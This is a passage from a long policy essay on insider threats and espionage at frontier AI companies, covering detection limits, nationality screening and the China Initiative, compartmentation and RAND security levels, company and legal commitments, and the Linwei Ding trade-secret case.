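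For most published detectors, the reported scores come from synthetic data. The usual benchmark is the CERT dataset, a set of simulated office logs in which random sampling generates the innocent behaviour. Real employees are much less predictable, because they change teams, cover for sick colleagues and open things by accident. A detector trained on a simulated office will therefore raise fewer false alarms there than in a real one. Even so, according to Kantchelian and colleagues, studies often report false alarm rates of about 1%. At ten million events a day, even a 0.1% rate would produce 10,000 daily alerts.

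*OrgForge-IT* (2026) notes that the CERT data also lack chat threads and code-review comments, which now hold much of an AI company's knowledge. *Chimera* (2025) argues that unrealistic data cause detectors to raise too many false alarms and work poorly when moved from one organisation to another. Both papers propose using language models to simulate more realistic companies. This may help, but a simulation contains only the kinds of spying its designers thought of.

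An experiment by Gelman and Hastings (2025), in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, shows another way scores can mislead. They had the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 write system logs, 1% of which contained signs of an insider. The same model then beat GPT-4o at finding those signs on almost every measure. It may be the better detector, or it may be better at spotting patterns it produced itself.

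### How real spies were caught

In many well-known cases, someone suspected the spy years before the arrest. A colleague of Ana Montes, the analyst who spied for Cuba, reported his doubts about her in 1996. A security officer interviewed her and dropped the matter. Four years later he heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent, and connected the case to Montes. At the CIA, Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while working for Moscow, and a colleague pointed out that he was living far beyond his salary. Robert Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, raised concerns in 1990. The bureau identified Hanssen ten years later, after buying a file from a former Russian intelligence officer.

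These stories are told with hindsight. We rarely hear about colleagues whose suspicions, unlike those about Montes, were wrong. One exception is the case of Sherry Chen, a Chinese-American hydrologist at the US National Weather Service. An official whom she had asked for information about dams reported her, and the FBI arrested her in 2014. Prosecutors dropped all charges five months later, and in 2022 the government agreed to pay her about $1.8 million.

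The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which surveys its members about cases they have investigated, found in its 2024 report that 43% of frauds were detected through tips, far more than through any other method. More than half of the tips came from employees. A leaked training recipe may be harder to notice than fraud, because fraud usually leaves a visible loss, while the laboratory still has its recipe after a leak.

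In the leading AI case, Google needed luck as well as monitoring to detect the copying of its files. According to the indictment, Linwei Ding began copying files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for a year. Google's monitoring system, Facade, had been running for about four years when he started. Google noticed the copying only in December 2023, when he uploaded more files from China. It then learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up, and searched his past activity. Ding worked on software for Google's AI data centres, so much of what he opened may have looked normal.

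Monitoring was still useful, because the old logs showed what he had taken and helped to convict him. The more dependable use of logs at an AI company may be to reconstruct what happened once investigators have a tip about where to look.

### Nationality as a screening cue

Narrowing the search by nationality, as some people would, works less well than the first test, even in an example that favours it. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 employees come from one country, and that four of the five insiders are among them. Someone from that country is then 16 times as likely to be an insider as anyone else. But 996 of the 1,000 are innocent, and the company misses the fifth insider. It would have to investigate 1,000 people to find four insiders, whereas the first test found 4.5 by flagging 54.

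A security officer could combine nationality with the first test. If four in five insiders came from that country, about 14 of the people flagged by the test would come from there, and 27% of those would be insiders, compared with 2% of the other 41. But no AI company has the data to know whether that is true. A company that investigated only the 14 would avoid just 41 conversations. Any insiders it found would also be from that country, so its records would seem to confirm the assumption.

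A foreign intelligence service can also recruit American citizens. Ahmad Abouammo, the other Twitter employee in the Saudi case, is one, as are Montes and Glenn Duffie Shriver.

The better security argument is that foreign governments can put pressure on researchers. A government can threaten a researcher's relatives or question the researcher on a visit home. An employer who refuses to consider this leaves those researchers to deal with it alone.

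Nationality is a crude measure of how exposed someone is to foreign pressure. An engineer born in Ohio may have a wife whose parents live in Tehran, while one born in Shanghai may have no relatives left there. The US government asks every applicant for a security clearance about foreign relatives and interests, and weighs how likely these are to cause a conflict. A company can address some of this exposure without questioning staff about their families, by lending a clean laptop to everyone who travels to certain countries and giving all staff a number to call if someone threatens a relative.

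Researchers will call that number only if they expect help, which is unlikely at a company that treats everyone from China as a suspect.

Such a company would also suspect a large part of its workforce. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, studied researchers with top papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among those working at American companies and universities, 38% took their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. When Meta set up its Superintelligence Lab in mid-2025, all 11 of the researchers it named were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to the New York Times. Meta's group is one small team, and MacroPolo used place of study as a stand-in for origin. The leading laboratories don't publish the nationalities of their staff.

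### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department's China Initiative shows some of the harm such efforts can do. Launched in November 2018, it was the department's first campaign against economic espionage to single out one country. The department ended it under that name in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official who made that decision, said he had found no sign that prosecutors acted out of bias, but that the name had created a harmful perception that they did.

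Just Security's *Amid New Trial, End of Chinese Espionage "Initiative" Brings Little Relief* cites an MIT Technology Review count of 77 cases brought in three years under the China Initiative. Nearly 90% of the people charged were of Chinese heritage. At the time, the FBI said it had more than 2,000 active investigations into Chinese technology theft. A counterintelligence investigation can end with a warning or blocked access instead of a trial, so the gap between the two numbers isn't an error rate. But a visit from the FBI can damage a professor's career even if no charge follows.

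The campaign did catch spies and thieves. Xu was convicted during it, and Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) mentions several guilty verdicts, some in clear cases of economic espionage. The record at universities was much poorer. The Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021) reports that university cases had produced four convictions by September 2021, and that the government offered no evidence of espionage or stolen secrets in any of them. Outside the universities, prosecutors had won convictions or guilty pleas in four of 16 prosecutions over espionage and trade secrets, and some of the other 12 had yet to reach trial.

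Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee was the first professor to stand trial. Prosecutors accused him of hiding a connection with a Beijing university while NASA funded his research. The jury couldn't agree, and the judge then acquitted him of all six charges. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says the judge's opinion "laid bare the weakness" of the FBI's case. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped all charges a year later. By then his laboratory had closed and his research group had dispersed.

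Thorp (2022), editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, argued in the editorial *The China Initiative must end* that the illegal activity the initiative uncovered didn't justify the heartache and expense. Its defenders could answer that it also deterred illegal activity, but this is hard to check because deterrence doesn't show up in court records.

#### Did prosecutors treat Chinese defendants differently?

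A high share of Chinese defendants could reflect prejudice or more trade-secret theft by China. *Red Scare?* (Fang and Li, 2021) therefore examines what happened after defendants were charged. If prosecutors require less evidence to charge Chinese suspects, a larger share of those cases should fail. The study covers 419 defendants, including companies, charged under the Economic Espionage Act from 1996 to June 2021, and infers people's ethnicity mainly from their names.

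Among defendants whose cases had closed, 30 of the 99 with Chinese names (30.3%) were acquitted or had their cases dismissed, compared with 39 of the 215 others (18.1%). Convicted defendants with Chinese names also received longer sentences, averaging 37.1 months compared with 24.7 for the others. The gap in sentences is weaker evidence of prejudice than the gap in acquittals and dismissals, because stealing for a foreign government carries a heavier penalty than stealing for a local rival, and in most cases with Chinese defendants the theft allegedly benefited China.

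The comparison of dismissals has problems too. Fugitives don't appear among the closed cases, and 24 of the 33 fugitives had Chinese names. If the guiltiest suspects were the most likely to flee, the remaining cases would be weaker on average even without prejudice. Averages can also mislead when one group includes more obvious cases than the other, even if prosecutors apply the same standard to both. Fang and Li found similar results when they looked only at borderline cases, and concluded that prejudice "may have tainted" the decisions.

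Andrew Kim, a lawyer, had earlier reached a similar result in *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a study of 187 defendants charged between 1997 and 2015. He found that Chinese and other Asian defendants were twice as likely to be innocent, by which he meant that the government never proved them guilty of anything. He later led a study for the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans. It found that more than 20% of defendants of Chinese descent were never convicted, compared with 11% of those of Western descent, according to the South China Morning Post's *US espionage prosecutions ‘discriminatory’ against Chinese and Asian defendants*. All three studies draw on largely the same court cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

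#### Scientists who left or thought about it

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Some 72% didn't feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them, mostly because they feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form. Yet 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

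The respondents chose to take part, which probably exaggerates the harm, according to the study. Many who think about leaving may also never do so. Xie and colleagues found that the number returning to China had been rising for years before 2018 and rose somewhat faster afterwards, but remained very small compared with the number who stayed. Song-Chun Zhu, a leading AI researcher, was among those who returned. He gave up a post at UCLA and now heads an AI institute at Peking University.

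American computer science departments kept hiring professors of Chinese descent. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) counted 1,078 of them, about half of whom had started since 2018. Their number had grown by about 10% a year since 2000. This is somewhat reassuring, but the study counted only people still in their posts, so it can't show how many had left.

Evidence about the work itself is firmer, though it comes from medicine. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began investigating scientists who hadn't declared foreign support. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared about 35,000 American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with about 78,000 who had worked with colleagues elsewhere. After 2018, the first group published only about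 2% less than expected, but citations of their work fell by about 10%. The drop began in 2019, before the pandemic.

The disclosed investigations involved 214 scientists, and the effect reached far beyond the people under suspicion. Interviews suggested that researchers lost funding, students and collaborators, and avoided new projects with China out of caution. *Pandora's Box* reports that in 2024 the NIH's director acknowledged "unintended consequences" for Asian and Asian American researchers.

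AI companies differ from these universities. Their staff rarely need federal grants, and a company can't prosecute anyone. But a company that made its Chinese engineers feel as those scientists did would risk losing them to a nearby competitor, which would be almost as bad for the security of its secrets as losing them abroad.

### What anti-discrimination law allows

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employers with 15 or more staff from treating people worse because of their race or national origin, which includes ancestry. A company therefore can't refuse to hire engineers because they were born in China, or monitor only its Chinese-born engineers, and a sincere worry about espionage is not a general defence.

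The Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that Title VII doesn't forbid employers from preferring citizens, unless the preference is a cover for discrimination by national origin. However, immigration law protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents from losing a job over their citizenship status. It doesn't protect people on temporary work visas in the same way, so a company may decline to sponsor visas, but it can't sponsor Indian engineers and turn away Chinese ones because of where they come from.

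The exceptions for national security are narrow. If a law or presidential order requires a clearance for a post, the employer can reject someone who doesn't have one. Export-control rules can also require a company to get a licence before it shows certain technology to a foreign employee, even inside the United States, and whether it needs one may depend on the employee's citizenship. The company doesn't need a licence for permanent residents or refugees. The Justice Department told employers in 2023 that these rules don't justify hiring only citizens.

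Companies have more freedom with rules that apply to everyone. They can monitor access to the model weights, require all staff to declare outside income, and issue clean laptops based on where an employee is travelling. If such a rule disadvantages one group much more than others, an employee can challenge it, and the company has to show that the job requires it. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but employees can still sue.

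British law prohibits discrimination by nationality as well as by national origin. It allows an exception for safeguarding national security if the measure is proportionate, but an employer that excluded a thousand people to keep out four would struggle to show proportionality.

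## Limiting what one insider can take

Even the two unusually good tests in the earlier example missed one or two of the five insiders at a company of 5,000. So a company also has to limit what any one employee can take, including an employee it has no reason to suspect.

The simplest way is to give fewer people access. Suppose the five insiders could be anyone on the staff. If 1,000 people can open the model weights, the chance that at least one of them is an insider is 67%. If only 20 can, it is about 2%. In practice the risk is higher, because an intelligence service will target those 20. But it then has far fewer people to approach, and the company can look after each of them better.

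Experts disagree about how far to cut the number of people with access to model weights. RAND, an American research institute, interviewed about 30 specialists for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless at most a few dozen people have access, while others thought this limit unnecessary or unworkable.

### What each measure protects

*Compartmentation* means giving each person access only to the information their work needs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up about know-how, illustrates it with a fictional researcher, Dr Chen. She chooses training data and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe responds to different kinds of data. At a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. Under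 a basic need-to-know rule, the head of the other team sends her only a summary of how the data affects the results. Under a stricter system, the summary passes through a logged channel, which raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged anything. Under the strictest system, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe, and she receives the summary on a storage device while two people watch.

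Chen can do her job in every version, but she has less to give away each time. Compartmentation protects both files and tacit knowledge, because people can't reveal what they never learned. It works less well for senior researchers, who need to see how the parts fit together. AI tools can also undermine it. An internal coding assistant that can read all the company's code may show one team's methods to another, so it needs the same access restrictions as the person using it.

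Under two-person approval, nobody can copy the weights or change who has access to them without a second authorised person's consent. In the example above, the chance that two randomly chosen employees are both insiders is less than one in a million. It is more likely that a busy colleague will approve an insider's request without reading it. The measure protects files but does almost nothing to protect tacit knowledge, which an insider can share in conversation without anyone's approval.

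A company can also keep the weights on machines that let people use them without copying them. Researchers send in questions or training data and get back the model's answers or a test score. RAND points out that most work with a model doesn't require free access to all its weights. Some research does, such as studying what happens inside the model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force, would move that research into "weight enclaves", isolated networks that run only tested and approved code. Enclaves protect the weights, but researchers could still pass on what they learn by working in them.

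The draft also calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the connection carries at most 10 gigabytes a day. Copying the weights out would take 200 days, even for someone who had defeated every other control. But the limit wouldn't protect small files, such as a 2,000-word description of how to train the model, which would get through in less than a second. Some of the experts RAND consulted called the limit extremely useful, while others said it wouldn't work and would seriously disrupt legitimate use. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit might rule out training one model across several distant sites.

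Logging access may deter theft and can show afterwards what someone opened, but it doesn't prevent theft. Logs cover only files, while a canary trap can also expose a spoken leak. The company gives each person a slightly different version of a sensitive document, for example with one training setting changed. If that setting turns up at a rival, the company can tell whose copy leaked. But its own researchers may rely on the false setting.

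To protect conversations, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend phone-free areas and soundproof rooms for the most sensitive discussions. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers called for tighter control of employees' access to sensitive information after prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder, which he denies. Restricting access to rooms and searching them might stop a recorder, which restricting access to files would not, but neither measure can stop participants from remembering what was said.

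### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels for protecting model weights, SL1 to SL5, based on the attacker each level should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Assumed budget for one operation | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Not covered |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Not covered |
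| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | Up to $1 million | Covered, with few resources beyond their own access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | Up to $10 million | Covered, including those with a state's help |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | Covered; nobody has unsupervised physical access to the weights |

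RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2. A company at SL3 may be able to stop an angry engineer who acts alone, but could still lose its weights to the same engineer if an intelligence service supplied the tools and a plan. The higher levels require several independent layers of security, on the assumption that some will fail: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels and disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 was enough against anyone, and others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

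In a July 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add five parallel levels for know-how. The report draws on a workshop with 20 experts, who considered human intelligence the most serious threat. It identifies six routes that the original report on weights did not list, including elicitation and former employees. A company can aim for different levels for its weights and its know-how. If it protects the weights against states but the know-how only against opportunists, the know-how would be exposed to a recruited researcher.

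In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology. The task force behind the March 2026 draft wants laboratories to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. The draft proposes five tiers of staff vetting, the top two of which include interviews with the employee and referees. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any private company can vet people well enough to stop a top-priority state operation, or whether governments would have to help. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national programme that would include personnel security in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

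### Where the laboratories stand

There is little public evidence of which level the laboratories have reached. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice at leading AI companies does not reach SL5, a standard that is still unfinished. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already use the measures in the two lowest know-how levels and could start on the third now. If so, many would still lack formal compartments and insider-threat programmes, which begin at the third level.

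Some companies appear to have fallen short even of SL2, which requires them to store weights only on servers. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that laboratories sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own laptops. The speaker expected the practice to decline, and it may have since.

### What companies promise about insiders

The leading companies publish safety frameworks that state what protections they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic has been the most explicit about which insiders it does not promise to stop. In May 2025 it applied a standard called ASL-3 to a new model, Claude Opus 4, partly to protect the weights from theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures, which included two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on outgoing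 data.

The same month, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" from the standard's scope. The earlier wording excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". After the change, the standard still covered an ordinary employee who tried to steal the weights, but not one working for any foreign service, however unsophisticated. Anthropic may still have had defences against such a person, but it did not promise that the standard would be enough. Other descriptions of the threat include these insiders. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), for instance, lists sophisticated insiders alongside states as threats to the data centres that train leading models.

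Anthropic has since rewritten the policy as version 3.0, published in February, which it describes as a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now centres on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, some with outside review, and moves its notes on the old safety levels to an appendix. The 2025 exclusion therefore shows what the company was willing to promise at the time and does not describe its current security.

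Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses RAND's scale. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. RAND left insiders out of SL2, so the recommendation for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks doesn't require protection against them. In practice Google goes further, using its detection system Facade to look for insider threats regardless of the model.

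OpenAI's April 2025 framework lists controls such as layered defences and minimal access for each employee, without using RAND's levels. Meta's February 2025 framework limits insiders directly by allowing only a core research team to access a high-risk model, and only a small number of experts to access a "critical" one. Meta promises further protection against theft only as far as it is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The companies revise these documents often, mostly at their own discretion.

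### Tents, closed buildings and new staff

The Financial Times revealed some of the physical measures in November 2026. According to Constantin's summary, OpenAI has walled off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has "internal risk" staff and says it also uses strict vetting and access controls.

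The tents and the closed building are physical compartmentation. They keep curious or recruited employees from other teams away from screens, whiteboards and conversations, which protects some tacit knowledge as well as files. They don't protect against the people who work inside. Meta's rule for senior vice-presidents is sensible because senior people are often allowed into places where they have no work to do.

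Ma reports that Revelio Labs counted 33 counterintelligence hires at Anthropic, 22 at OpenAI and 16 at Nvidia in 2026. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year.

These numbers are evidence that the companies are spending more on the problem, but not that they are safer. A count of hires leaves out resignations, company size and existing staff. It also depends on how Revelio classifies jobs. Anthropic, for example, was advertising for a threat-intelligence engineer, who may spend most of the day tracking hackers outside the company. New staff may also lack the authority to refuse a senior researcher access. A company may hire because it has just discovered a weakness, so the number can rise when security is weak. Better measures would be how many people can reach the weights, how quickly a leaver loses access, and whether a hired test team posing as insiders can get data out.

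### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. Signatories must state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders. They must also run background checks on people who could get access to unreleased weights, train staff to recognise and report insider threats, and tell the EU's AI Office within five days if weights are stolen. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta refused, though the Act still applies to it.

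The code requires companies to defend against "other expected threat actors", but does not explicitly mention insiders backed by a state. A company that has told investors it expects states to pressure its staff would find it hard to argue that such insiders fall outside this requirement.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company protects unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties", so it has to cover insiders. But the law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company can comply by following a weak framework. It risks a fine of up to $1 million if it breaks its commitments, even ambitious ones. It has to report a theft of weights to the state only if the theft leads to death or injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January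 2027, is broadly similar but has a shorter reporting deadline.

The European and Californian rules on frontier AI concentrate on model weights. An engineer who tells a foreign company which experiments failed may break a contract or trade-secret law, but these rules give the employer few specific steps to take about it.

### The cost to research

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, supervised young technicians who did calculations without knowing what they were for. He later recalled that they had solved three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them the purpose, they solved nine in three months, partly because they began inventing better methods. This is one man's anecdote, but it shows how compartmentation can slow work by keeping people from understanding it well enough to improve it.

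The same project shows the risk of openness. Scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, could discuss one another's work fairly freely. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect their third security level to cause noticeable inconvenience, and the top two to change how a company operates. The fourth includes checks on staff leaving secure rooms, strict rules on foreign travel and a duty to report certain relationships. The fifth would bar researchers from working remotely and might require them to live on site. Experts who favoured such measures and those who criticised them mostly agreed that strong security was needed and that the measures were burdensome, but they disagreed on whether the secrets justified them.

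Restricting staff to the information they need for their own work protects secrets from spies, but it can also hide mistakes from colleagues. A researcher who can't see another team's data can't point out that its safety test is badly designed. Outside reviewers need even more help from staff, because they start with no access. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* that in autumn 2026 OpenAI parted with two safety researchers and a programme manager who had allegedly shared sensitive details with an outside group that tests AI. A company must be able to enforce its confidentiality rules, but colleagues who see such departures may tell future testers too little.

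In an earlier dispute, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He also said he had previously annoyed managers by warning board members that the company was poorly protected against theft by foreign states. OpenAI said his warnings had not led to his departure.

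Companies can reduce this conflict by deciding in advance who may show what to outside reviewers, and by giving those reviewers supervised access to the model instead of copies. They also need a way for staff to report concerns without going through the manager they are worried about. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat whistleblower protection as a security measure and include it in their second level. An employee with a safe way to complain has less reason to take documents to an outsider, and less of a grievance for a recruiter to exploit.

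### People who leave

When researchers resign, the company can cancel their accounts and collect their laptops, but it can't take back what they remember. The experts RAND consulted thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit former employees. Some people who leave don't realise that a useful trick they remember is confidential.

A non-compete clause bars a former employee from working for competitors for a set period. In California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based, such clauses are void for almost all employees, even if they signed them in another state. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a court blocked the rule and the agency later dropped its appeal. English courts enforce non-competes that are reasonable in length and scope. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed non-competes of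 up to a year on some staff in Britain, while continuing to pay them.

A long notice period can have a similar effect. Under "garden leave", common in Britain, the employee stays on the payroll but loses access and can't start another job. In California an employer can offer to pay someone to wait, but can't force them to stay.

A delay helps because knowledge goes out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that pace continued, a method twice as efficient as everyone else's would lose its lead in about eight months, so a year's leave would remove much of its value. Knowledge of failed experiments may keep its value longer.

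Neither kind of delay is much use against covert recruitment. A non-compete clause works when the old employer can see where someone has gone and recognise a competitor. The employer may not recognise a front company with an unfamiliar name as a competitor, and a leaver who secretly answers questions for a fee hasn't visibly joined one. Whoever directs the recruit from abroad can also ignore an English court order, though the recruit may not be able to.

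Confidentiality agreements cover more situations, because they forbid disclosure to anyone and can continue after the job ends. But the line between a company's secrets and a departing employee's general skills is often unclear, and a breach is hard to prove if it happened in conversation. In the United States, trade-secret law protects people who confidentially report a suspected crime to the government or a lawyer, whatever they have signed.

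Broad agreements can do harm. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after press reports. Such a promise protects a company's reputation more than its secrets, and makes former employees less willing to tell the company about a strange job offer.

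A specific agreement is more useful, especially to an honest employee who is leaving. At the exit interview, the company can go through the subjects that are confidential, including failed experiments, and name someone to call with questions later. An engineer like the Blue Ocean designer in Taiwan would then know that he can't tell a new manager why his old team's design overheated, whoever owns the new company.

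## Proving in court that a foreign state is behind it

Prosecutors can charge an engineer who gives a former employer's secrets to a front company, even if the engineer never learned who owned the company. To convict the engineer of spying, they also have to prove a link to a foreign government, which cut-outs and nominees are used to hide.

American prosecutors usually choose among three offences. Two come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, and the third comes from the older law on foreign agents under which a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, the former Twitter employee.

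| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage | Acting as an unregistered foreign agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Must a trade secret be involved?** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Link to a foreign government** | None needed | Defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit one | Defendant agreed to act under its direction or control |
| **Maximum prison sentence per count** | 10 years | 15 years | 10 years |

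A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. A record of failed experiments can qualify. In an ordinary theft case, prosecutors must also show that the defendant intended someone other than the owner to benefit financially, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner.

For economic espionage, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. The law counts foreign officials as part of the government, along with any organisation that the government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. A state-owned chipmaker would count, but a private Chinese start-up normally would not.

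A cut-out makes little difference to a theft charge, because prosecutors don't have to prove who ended up with what the defendant took. It makes the other two charges much harder to prove. Suppose a recruiter tells an engineer that the client is a private investor in Singapore, and the engineer sells the recruiter a secret training recipe. The engineer has probably committed theft. But he neither intended nor knew that a government would benefit, even if a ministry provided the money. Nor did he agree to work under a government's direction, since he thought his instructions came from a businessman. Prosecutors could argue that he deliberately avoided learning the truth, which American courts can treat as knowledge, but carelessness isn't enough.

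Most of the people convicted in the earlier cases had no such excuse. Dickson Yeo knew that his handlers were intelligence operatives. Xu Yanjun, who invited aviation engineers to China, was an intelligence officer himself, so his job connected him to the Chinese state.

An openly state-owned buyer also makes the link easier to prove. In 2014 a jury convicted Walter Liew, a Californian businessman, of economic espionage for selling DuPont's method of making a white pigment to companies controlled by the Chinese state. He was sentenced to 15 years. American prosecutors did not convict the buyer, a state-owned group called Pangang. It spent years disputing whether they had properly served it with a summons, then claimed immunity as part of a foreign state. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped the charges for good, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026).

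### What Linwei Ding took

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as a software engineer for its supercomputing data centres. In May 2022 he began copying information from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop. He converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. By April 2023 he had transferred 1,255 documents, or roughly 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

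Prosecutors said 105 of the documents were trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. Those documents described Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They covered how to build the machines that train and run models, not the weights of any model, and that knowledge could help a rival with every model it made.

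While he was copying the files, Ding was looking for work in China. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says that around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company, Zhisuan, and acting as its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

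In November 2023 he presented the company in Beijing at an event run by the investment firm MiraclePlus, according to The Wire China (2026). Late that year he applied to a talent programme in Shanghai and, according to the Justice Department, said in his application that he planned to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to international standards. In December, less than two weeks before resigning from Google, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

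At the trial, his lawyers argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets, and that prosecutors and Google were treating breaches of workplace rules as crimes. "You can be a bad employee," one of them told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). On 29 January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each crime for every category of secret. The FBI called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

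### Why the espionage convictions fell

In June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to order a new trial but put off deciding whether prosecutors had proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and left the seven theft convictions in place. Such an acquittal is unusual because the judge must find that no rational jury could have convicted on the evidence.

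One problem was timing, because a person commits economic espionage only if they have the required intent or knowledge at the time of the theft. The thefts that prosecutors described to the jury ended in April 2023, but their best evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from that September or later. Chhabria said at a hearing that it was a "real stretch" to infer that Ding already had that intention in the spring.

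The prosecutors had two answers. In the first, Casey Boome argued that a jury could reasonably find that Ding had the plan from May 2022, when the copying began, and carried it out in 2023. Juries often have to infer what someone intended from what they did afterwards, so this argument isn't unusual. But the earlier evidence fits equally well with an engineer who wanted a better job or his own company.

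Molly Priedeman, another prosecutor, argued that the December 2023 download was part of the same continuing crime, which would mean Ding committed part of that crime after he began courting the state. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete by April, and that prosecutors had never told the jury that the December download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said prosecutors could have fixed this at trial "with a few sentences".

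Chhabria also found the later evidence weak, so the case might have failed even with better timing. He saw no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. Chhabria wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

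This is the more debatable part of the ruling. Prosecutors said that Ding meant to help two state-controlled organisations build a supercomputer and develop AI chips, and a state body presumably benefits from getting a supercomputer. But the Chinese state is such a large buyer that, if hoping for a government customer were enough, almost anyone who stole a trade secret to start a business in China could count as a spy.

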